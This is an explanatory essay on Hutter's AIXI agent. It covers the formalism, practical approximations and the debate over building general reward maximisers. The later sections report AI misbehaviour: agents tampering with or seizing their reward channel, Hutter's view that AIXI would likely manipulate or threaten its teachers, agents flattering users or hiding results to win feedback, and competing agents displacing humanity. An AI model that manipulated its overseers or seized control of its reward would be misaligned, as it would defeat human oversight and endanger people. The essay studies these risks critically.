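# Whether universal reinforcement learning agents such as AIXI should be built

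## What AIXI is and what building one could mean

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible in any environment a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in a report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the probability distribution the agent uses to make predictions.

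No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have programmed rough approximations of it, and much of today's AI research aims to build a similar system, one that acts in many different settings and learns from reward. Hutter and Shane Legg, who together wrote a definition of intelligence that grew out of AIXI, now both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies doing that research. People disagree about whether anyone should build such agents, partly because they use "build" to mean at least three different things. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what AIXI consists of.

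### The loop of action, observation and reward

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of AI that trains or designs agents to choose actions that earn a high total reward, where the reward is a numerical signal. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives moving a limb as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards can be very sparse. In chess, for example, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's only information about its environment is the history of past actions, observations and rewards.

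Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the loop with a guessing game. In each cycle, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the history. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, zero or two may be the better guess, and a good player will notice after some rounds and switch.

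The agent's goal is the same in every environment, but its behaviour depends on what earns reward there. Legg and Hutter compare this to animal training, where the animal wants treats and the trainer decides which trick earns one. (An animal that gets into the bag of treats needs no tricks, and the corresponding possibility for machines, reward tampering, matters a great deal to people who oppose building them.)

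### From programs to a decision

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains that most RL theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action. Hutter replaces this with the much weaker assumption that the true environment is computable, meaning that some program could read the agent's actions and print the observations and rewards that follow. The environment can involve chance, as long as a program can compute the odds. For example, a program can compute that a fair coin has equal odds of heads and tails, even though it can't predict the result of a toss. The class therefore contains chess, coin-tossing games and, if physics is computable, the whole physical world, including people. The computability of physics is a widely accepted conjecture, though *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the physicist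 Roger Penrose has made proposals that go against it.

The agent does not know which program is the true one, so it needs a starting probability for each. AIXI takes these from the universal prior, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, which halves the probability for each extra bit of program length. A 10-bit program starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, roughly one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. No program starts at zero, so the agent can in principle come to believe in any computable environment.

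The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend it with a question of the kind found in intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. Both rules fit the data, and people pick the simpler one.

How short a program is depends on the programming language. Switching from one universal language to another adds at most the length of a translator program, which is a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable languages, but Leike proved that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

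After each cycle the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. A deterministic program that predicted anything else drops to zero permanently. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a bound on the agent's total prediction error. The expected squared difference between its predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all cycles, never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, where μ is the true environment and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693 however long the agent runs, so its predictions must eventually become very good. The bound covers only the actions the agent takes, as Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic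 Intelligence*, so the agent can remain wrong about actions it never tries.

The remaining part is planning. For every action open to it, the agent works through all possible courses of events up to some last cycle, adds up the reward along each, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total. It assumes throughout that it will go on choosing well later. The whole agent fits in one line:

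$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle the agent counts. The distance between them is the agent's horizon.
- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward of cycle $k$.
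- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program, standing for one possible environment.
- The condition under the last sum selects the programs that, given the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, print exactly $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$. That string consists of the past as it happened plus one imagined future.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight under the universal prior.
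- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward in the imagined future.
- Each $\sum_{o r}$ runs over everything the environment might return in that cycle, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to choose again.
- $\arg\max$ means "the action for which everything to the right is largest".

The formula applies Bayes' rule through the condition under the last sum, which excludes every program inconsistent with the past. Dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs would turn their weights into probabilities, but that total is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. The formula uses only deterministic programs. Veness and colleagues also give an equivalent form whose hypotheses are probabilistic environments, which is more convenient for examples.

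Hutter regards the horizon, the number of cycles the agent looks ahead, as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Legg and Hutter illustrate its effect with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives sixteen times the reward that resting in that cycle would. An agent that looks one cycle ahead therefore rests forever, while one that looks two cycles ahead climbs. Instead of a cut-off, designers often use a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for each cycle of delay. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.95 plans about 20 cycles ahead.

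Without a limit on its horizon, an agent can put off reward forever. Hutter describes an environment in which working k days in a row earns k² days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. Ten days of work earn 100 days off, and eleven earn 121. An agent with a known lifetime works for a while and then stops. An agent with an infinite horizon always calculates that it would do better to work one more day, so it never receives any reward.

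This kind of planning also determines how much AIXI explores. RL researchers usually have to decide how an agent should balance experimenting with exploiting what it already knows, and many add random actions or a bonus for novelty. AIXI needs neither, because it tries something unfamiliar when the information is likely to raise later reward by more than the reward lost by trying it, and it stops once there is nothing useful left to learn.

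### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible environments, A and B, whose programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. In every cycle the agent can go left or right. Going left earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right does the reverse. Assume also that all rewards arrive at the end, so the agent cannot use them to find out which environment it is in while it is still moving.

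In the first cycle, left is worth 0.8 on average and right 0.2, so the agent goes left. It then sees a red light, which had probability 1/8 in environment A and 1 in environment B. The agent multiplies each environment's weight by that probability, which gives 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 for A and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for B. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent goes right in the second cycle.

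| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Expected payment, left | Expected payment, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the red light | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After the red light | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Environment A began with a head start of two bits, a factor of four. The red light counted against it by a factor of eight, which was enough to reverse the order. In general, a head start of n bits disappears once the evidence favours the rival by more than 2ⁿ to 1. This happens quickly when programs are short, but it may take a great deal of experience when an environment's program runs to thousands of bits.

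The example also shows how a planner values information. Suppose the environment gave rewards immediately and the agent had exactly two cycles. Going left first would then prove A if the reward was 1 and B if it was 0. The agent could then earn 1 in the second cycle either way, so going left first has an expected total of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. An agent that learned nothing from its first move could expect only 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The difference of 0.2 is the value of the information, and the alternating sums and maxima in the formula include it automatically.

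### In what sense AIXI is optimal

If B had been the true environment all along, a crude agent that always went right would have beaten AIXI by one payment. This does not contradict the claim that AIXI is optimal, because that claim is about an average. As Genewein and colleagues state it, no agent has a higher expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may do better in any particular environment.

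No agent can do better than all others in every environment. Hutter proves this with a pair of environments in which the first action determines all future reward. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, and action 1 leads to no reward ever. In the other, the actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, there is one environment in which it will never get any reward. Learning doesn't help, because the agent can find out which environment it is in only after it has acted. In such a case, AIXI chooses the action that is rewarded in the simpler environment.

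Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Leike later showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to other agents. AIXI is distinguished by its optimal average performance across environments, which is a reason to prefer it only to the extent that the prior used to weight those environments is justified.

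Legg and Hutter turned this average into a definition of intelligence. Their informal version is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, Legg-Hutter intelligence, gives an agent π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 (which keeps the sums finite without discounting), $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is that environment's weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complicated environment but is useless in nearly all others. It scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because such a program can exploit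 some regularity in almost any environment.

AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI, so the score gives no reason to be impressed by AIXI to anyone who doubts that the measure captures intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* offers independent arguments for the measure, mainly that it agrees with many informal definitions and ranks simple agents in a sensible order, but the weights it gives to different environments remain contested. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge a further criticism, that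 average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

The score also cannot be computed exactly, although a computer can approach it with ever longer calculation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore develops a practical substitute.

### Three things "build it" can mean

Someone who asks whether people should build AIXI might mean AIXI itself, a computable approximation of AIXI, or any powerful general reward maximiser.

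Nobody can build AIXI, because to choose a single action it would have to weigh infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running. Hutter wrote in 2012 that a computer given ever more time could converge on AIXI's choices. Leike proved that this is impossible for AIXI, but possible for agents that perform arbitrarily close to it. Arguments about AIXI are therefore about an ideal, and can show what unlimited reward maximisation would look like, but not by themselves that any machine would behave that way.

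Hutter's original report of 2000 already described a computable approximation of AIXI, called AIXItl. He wanted an agent at least as intelligent as any rival that used no more computing time, but noted that such an agent may not exist, so he settled for one that takes a constant factor longer. In each cycle, AIXItl runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps. Each program proposes an action, and AIXItl follows the proposal with the highest reward that it can formally guarantee, which requires a built-in system of logic for checking proofs. Hutter showed that AIXItl is at least as good, in a sense he defines, as any other agent within the same limits on time and program length.

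AIXItl is impractical because of the constant factor in its running time, which is on the order of t · 2ˡ steps per cycle. Limiting program length to 100 bits, about the information in a dozen characters of text, still leaves more than 10³⁰ programs to run for each decision. AIXItl shows that a computable agent can have this kind of guarantee, but it has no use as a design.

Veness and colleagues produced the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run by replacing both its learning and its planning methods. For learning, they replaced the class of all programs with models that predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of preceding bits. A data-compression technique called context tree weighting lets a computer average over all such models at once, with more weight on the simpler ones. For planning, they replaced exhaustive search, which takes exponentially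 more computation as the horizon grows, with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples hundreds or thousands of possible futures and samples the promising ones most. Programs for the board game Go were already using the same family of methods.

The researchers tested their agent on nine small problems without giving it the rules. These included mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. With enough experience and search, the agent came close to the best possible play on the eight smaller problems and did at least as well on them as the two rival algorithms the researchers tested. It sometimes needed a lot of experience, about five million cycles for Kuhn poker.

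The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The maze measures 17 by 17 squares and the game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent received a few bits about nearby walls, visible ghosts and the smell of food. It looked four moves ahead and based its predictions on 96 bits of history, which is less than four cycles at 26 bits each. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Full Bayesian exploration required too much computation, so the researchers had to add random exploratory moves, which AIXI would not need. They also wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

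This was an achievement at the time, because it had been unclear whether AIXI could guide any practical algorithm. In 2012 Hutter wrote that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned the hundreds of arcade games of the 1980s by trial and error alone, and that a variant of the new agent could probably do it. Within three years, a different kind of agent came close. The deep Q-network, which Mnih and colleagues published in 2013 and 2015, learned Atari games from raw pixels and, as Leike reports, reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. It combined a neural network with Q-learning, a standard RL method from decades earlier, and used no universal prior or mixture of programs.

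That episode is a good reason to treat a general reward maximiser as a separate thing to build. The term covers any agent that plans well across many domains to maximise future reward, whether or not its designers know of AIXI. The deep Q-network was far too limited to count, but it came out of the kind of work that might lead to one. The plausible candidates today are large neural networks that companies train first to predict text and then by RL. One of the main disagreements is whether such networks pursue reward or merely behave in ways that reward has reinforced.

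Work on approximating AIXI, which Genewein and colleagues review, has continued, mostly in theory. Grau-Moya and colleagues argued in 2024 that training a large network to predict well over a sufficiently broad range of data could in principle lead to Solomonoff's universal predictor. Catt and colleagues in 2023, and Kim and Lee in 2026, showed that AIXI's predictor could in principle take over most of the agent's work. Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of the world they reason about and share it with others like themselves. Together, the results on prediction suggest a view of language models in which pretraining on text crudely approximates universal prediction, and adding search and planning would complete the AIXI design.

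Genewein and colleagues find this suggestive, but they call the supporting arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also write that deriving practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive" and that the theory is not the main driver of modern AI. These concessions carry some weight because the group includes Hutter and Legg.

So an argument about one of the three does not automatically apply to another. A theorem about AIXI applies to a trained neural network only if the network resembles AIXI in the respect the theorem depends on. Similarly, AIXI approximations have not got much beyond small games, but this is no evidence that general reward maximisers are infeasible.

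### Four answers

Some people hold that researchers should build general reward maximisers, because an agent able to learn any task would be worth more than any collection of narrower tools. Others hold that governments should forbid powerful reward maximisers, because an agent that plans far ahead for reward would have good reason to take control of that reward away from people. A third view is that researchers should build only safer relatives, such as agents that count reward over short periods or hand difficult decisions to a trusted person, or predictors that choose no actions. A fourth view is that AIXI differs so much from any machine people are likely to make that its theory can settle very little about what they should build.

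## The case for building general reward maximisers

The best-known advocates of building general reward maximisers are David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL. They want agents that learn mostly from their own experience rather than from human examples, and expect such agents to exceed human abilities, though neither is trying to build AIXI. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), an online article about his plans, puts the company's reported seed funding at around a billion dollars, the largest seed round any European start-up has raised.

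Hutter and Leike, who developed the theory of AIXI, supply further arguments, though they are more cautious about what follows from them.

### What such an agent could do

Leike ends his thesis by arguing that machines able to do any human work would free people from all the labour they do not want. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near the maximum, since people only barely cross the threshold for language and science. Engineers who built human-level AI would therefore probably go on to surpass it. Hutter expects general AI at or above the human level to affect society far more than all previous inventions combined.

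Part of that expectation is about speed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) repeats an argument that goes back to Solomonoff. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and computers as capable as people then take over the research. Their first doubling also takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter thinks physical limits will probably prevent this, but today's computers are so far from those limits that the process could transform the world long before it stopped.

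He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thinks superhuman machines might shorten that to a month or a week. Solomonoff's argument works only if thinking speed is all that limits research. A planner who thinks twice as fast does not make a factory or a clinical trial run twice as fast. Hutter himself calls his predictions speculative.

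Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give more everyday examples. A health agent could follow a user's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice. A science agent could spend a long time looking for a new material, running simulations and suggesting experiments. Some of its steps would bring no immediate benefit, or would even be harmful in the short term, and would pay off only later. An agent with a short horizon would never take them. (Opponents of such agents worry about the long horizon for much the same reason.)

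Silver and Sutton also do not expect imitating people to be enough. They write that most of the human data that could still improve a strong system has already been used or soon will be, and that this data by definition does not contain new theorems and technologies. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond those ideas by testing them against the world.

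"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses AlphaProof as its main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

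None of this settles whether anyone should build such a machine, and the AIXI theorists Leike and Hutter do not claim that it does. Leike wrote in 2016 that nobody knew how to align strong AI with human values, even in theory, and that people were completely unprepared for the consequences. Hutter says he considers only which futures are plausible, not whether they are desirable.

### Whether reward is enough

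People who want a machine that can do any task still need a reason to make it a reward maximiser. Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton gave one in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They argued that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment would develop all the abilities people associate with intelligence, so nobody would have to design each one separately.

One of the paper's examples is a squirrel whose reward is how long it survives. To do well, it has to tell nuts from stones, remember where it buried the nuts and notice whether another squirrel is watching. A simple goal can therefore demand many skills if the world is complicated, whereas maximising reward in noughts and crosses would only produce a good player of that game.

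Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed reply in *Scalar reward is not enough*, going through the abilities one by one. They accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but have doubts about the others.

| Ability | Why a reward maximiser would develop it | Objection from Vamplew and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Misjudging the surroundings costs reward, and so does gathering information | The balance between these costs may be non-linear and may change over time |
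| Social intelligence | Other agents are part of the environment, so the agent learns to deal with them | Lasting cooperation needs a compromise between agents with different needs, which several objectives express more naturally |
| Language | Agents that communicate can coordinate | This explains basic communication, but people also use language to persuade someone while keeping that person's trust |
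| Generalisation | A complex environment keeps producing new situations | The agent can adapt to new situations, but it has no basis for adapting when the reward itself changes |

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that Silver and his co-authors repeat their claim instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is fair on at least one reading of the hypothesis. If survival is the reward, anyone can describe any useful ability as serving it after the fact, and no observation of a squirrel could count against the hypothesis.

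AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, introduces a modest version of the hypothesis, that maximising reward may be enough to *understand* intelligence. The case for building these agents depends on a bolder version, that maximising reward is enough to *produce* intelligence. A single pressure might have produced intelligence over the whole history of life and still be unable to do so on any computer a company can afford.

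The best evidence for the bold version comes from working programs. AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play both games, and other RL systems have matched or exceeded human performance at poker, StarCraft II and controlling data-centre cooling. But all of these had a clear reward, and most had a simulator to practise in. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind never progressed to open-ended real-world problems, which is why most researchers turned to language models. So the evidence shows that reward can be enough where somebody can state exactly what counts as success.

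### What a single number can express

Vamplew and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that reward is one number. *Reward is Enough* anticipates this objection and answers that a single number can represent several objectives if the designer weights them and adds them up. But a weighted sum rules out some choices that people might reasonably want.

Suppose a household robot can clean a room in three ways. The first scores 1 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 for speed and 1 for care, and the third scores 0.4 for both. If the designer gives speed a weight of $w$ and care a weight of $1 - w$, the three methods are worth $w$, $1 - w$ and 0.4. One of the first two is always worth at least 0.5, so the robot never picks the balanced method, even though many owners would prefer it to one that is either reckless or very slow.

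The designer could instead use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which gives the three methods rewards of 0, 0 and 0.4. This works for a single decision but can fail over several, because RL agents add up their rewards. A robot that alternates between the fast method and the careful one gets a total of 1 for each objective after two rounds, which beats the 0.8 it would get by using the balanced method twice. Yet its reward is 0 in both rounds. The designer could fix this by giving no reward until the end and then using the lower of the two totals. AIXI could handle such a reward, since it considers its whole history, but practical agents learn slowly when reward is so rare. The objection is therefore stronger against practical agents than against AIXI.

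Combining rewards into one number also makes it harder for an agent to adapt when its owner's priorities change. An agent that receives separate scores for speed and care can learn about both and switch its behaviour almost at once when its owner starts to value one of them more, whereas an agent that has only seen the combined score has to learn again.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, but the animals it produced have many. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Animals even have several signals for salt alone, from taste receptors to detectors of how concentrated the blood is. This shows that intelligent animals do not rely on a single signal, but also that a process with one objective can produce such animals. Supporters of the hypothesis could say that the second point is all they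 need, but this would be an uncomfortable defence. Animals do not necessarily represent reproduction internally as a goal, and an agent trained on a single reward might likewise end up pursuing something else.

The reward hypothesis is the related claim that every goal can be written as a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains when it holds, using a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues. The theorem defines a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. A reward function that depends only on the current situation can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns the role of time in the preferences.

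Some ordinary human preferences break these axioms. The first, completeness, requires a definite ranking (or a tie) between any two outcomes, but someone may feel unable to rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. Another axiom, independence, conflicts with common attitudes to risk. In a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $u$ is the value a person places on each prize, in millions, the first choice requires

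$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires exactly the opposite. So no assignment of values to the prizes, and hence no reward based on such values, can produce both choices.

Defenders of the axioms can reply that these preferences are mistakes, and that a machine would be better off without them. That is plausible for the Allais gambles but less so for happiness and justice, where refusing to put both on one scale may be a considered moral view. Abel and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind, still regard RL as a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents, but they advise designers to find out what they give up when they write a goal as a reward. For a weak system the loss may not matter, because people can correct the results. They would have fewer chances to correct the results of an agent that was much better than people at maximising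 reward.

### Rewards drawn from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025) propose training agents on "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent's advice is followed. Companies often train language models on rewards from human judges, who rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the judges fail to appreciate. With grounded rewards, an agent that suggested a cake recipe would get its feedback from the person who ate the cake instead of an expert who read the recipe.

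Many other measurements could serve as the reward, including exam results, heart rate, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent maximising any one of these would be hard to steer towards what people want, so they propose having a neural network choose the reward. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and the network combines suitable measurements, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps taken, into one number. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

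The scheme has two levels, which one can write as

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(x_t, u_t)\Big], \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[F]$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the measurements at time $t$, $u_t$ for the agent's exchanges with the user, and $\theta$ for the adjustable settings of the reward network. In the first equation, the agent learns the policy $\pi_\theta$ that earns the most reward $r_\theta$ under the current settings. The second adjusts those settings so that the resulting agent gets the best feedback $F$ from the user.

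Suppose the network at first counts only steps. The agent learns to make its user walk as much as possible, and the user complains of exhaustion. The network then starts to count sleep as well, and the agent changes its advice. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of such feedback could identify and correct misalignment while the agent does most of its learning unsupervised.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with David Silver and Richard Sutton that powerful AI will consist of RL agents. He thinks it will have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 program that learned to play games by building its own model of them, than with language models. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in broad outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about them.

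*Foom & Doom 2* gives some reasons why an RL agent may not do what its programmers want. Programmers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language, so an agent may satisfy the code in a way they never wanted. It may also learn a goal that matched the reward during training but differs from it in new situations. And an agent that keeps learning on its own indefinitely may change in ways its designers did not test.

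Silver and Sutton partly answer the point about code, since their reward network would start from a goal that the user states in words. But their design relies on the user's feedback to correct everything else, and has no way to correct the feedback itself. An agent could get good feedback by making its user healthier, but also by flattering them or hiding bad results. Hutter answers "Likely yes" when asked whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. Feedback also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. Silver and Sutton offer their scheme as a sketch of one approach that might work. It shows that a reward can respond to people's wishes, but not that a highly capable agent would refrain from interfering with the feedback process.

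### Learning how an agent will behave before building it

Another argument for universal agents is that their designers know exactly what the agents are trying to do. AIXI is defined by a one-line equation, so mathematicians can try to prove how it would behave. Nobody can write an equation for the aims of a large neural network.

Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its reward depends partly on its own condition, such as its battery level, and partly on praise and punishment from teachers. He lists questions about the robot and says researchers must settle some of them before they risk letting it loose. He has a formal result that AIXI would learn from an informative teacher. He thinks it would probably improve itself, and copy itself if it expected the copies to be useful. It would probably not take the equivalent of drugs, since an early death would reduce its total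 reward. He leaves open whether it would be friendly or psychopathic.

Most of these answers are informal guesses, but Leike's thesis contains a rigorous one about what happens when several learning agents meet. Leike proved that, in any computable game, agents whose performance eventually approaches the best possible will come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

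AIXI-like agents have no such guarantee. Leike describes a case in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could easily do better, but it started with a strong belief that playing anything else would bring zero reward forever, so it never tries and never learns that it is wrong. Even agents that reach an equilibrium may not cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other, constant betrayal is also an equilibrium.

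Leike compares such results to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Shannon described a program that searches through all possible continuations, which no computer could do, but 46 years later Deep Blue used his ideas to beat Kasparov. Leike hopes that a theory of general agents will help safety research in a similar way.

This is a good reason to study universal agents, but it supports building them only if the answers are reassuring. The answers so far are mixed, and Hutter's own expectation that AIXI would manipulate its teachers is not reassuring. Researchers have used the same mathematics to prove safety properties for altered agents, which supports building those agents instead.

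### Whether people should welcome their successors

General reward maximisers that surpassed people in every respect might replace them as the dominant force on Earth. Most people would consider this a decisive reason not to build such agents, but Sutton argues that people should accept or even welcome successors more intelligent than themselves.

This view is easier to hold if the succession will happen anyway. Hutter describes how it could come about without anyone deciding on it. He imagines a society of software agents that compete for computing power. Those that seek more of it tend to get it and spread, so competition produces ever more capable agents, which come to resemble AIXI as closely as their resources allow. People think too slowly to keep up, and soon can only watch. They can do so from a safe distance if the agents only make better use of a fixed amount of matter. But if the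 agents keep turning more matter into computers, people have to compete with them for resources, and Hutter expects people could at best flee for a while.

He thinks this would be hard to prevent because resisting technology and market forces is politically very difficult, and he compares the problem to the slow progress of climate change talks. But he does not think resistance is impossible. He thinks people's unwillingness to go ahead is the most likely thing to stop the process, though not very likely to. If people can still refuse, then those who build the machines are making a choice and have to justify it. Even if the outcome were inevitable, that would not make it good or justify hastening it, any more than it does for death.

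A defence of succession also needs a reason to think the successors' existence would be valuable. Hutter raises a possible reason when he asks whether the survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe might be a universal value. By that standard, it might not matter whether the species is human. He is also confident that any sufficiently intelligent system would be conscious, and that people could move their minds into computers and remain themselves, in which case some successors would be former humans.

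The moral objection is that people's claim to their lives and their world does not depend on being the most intelligent creatures in it, just as being cleverer does not entitle one person to take another's home. Legg-Hutter intelligence is an especially poor basis for such a claim, since it measures how much reward an agent can earn, not whether its goals are worthwhile. Hutter's confidence about machine consciousness is a personal belief, and in his survey of the theory he says that whether AIXI is conscious is beyond his expertise.

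His account of the competition makes the objection stronger. He expects the surviving agents to limit their hostility only where that serves their interests, and the value of an individual life to drop once copying one costs almost nothing. Someone who would be glad to leave the world to wise and happy machines might still see no reason to leave it to the winners of a fight over computing power.

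One possible reply is that every generation hands the world to successors whose values it cannot control, and most parents are content to do so. But children share most of their parents' nature, and later generations have usually been able to undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If people handed control to machines and regretted it, they might be unable to take it back.

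## The case that powerful reward maximisers should not be built

Hutter also co-wrote a formal argument against building powerful relatives of AIXI. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would seize the process that delivers its reward. In an article for The Conversation, Hutter and Michael Cohen concluded that people would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

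Cohen's argument assumes that the designers have chosen the reward perfectly, whereas many warnings about RL concern badly chosen rewards. He dislikes the usual term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about what to reward. He thinks the problem is that any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, which the agent can interfere with.

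### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This assumption sets aside disputes about values and measurement. Someone points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Like AIXI, the agent has to learn how its actions affect that number.

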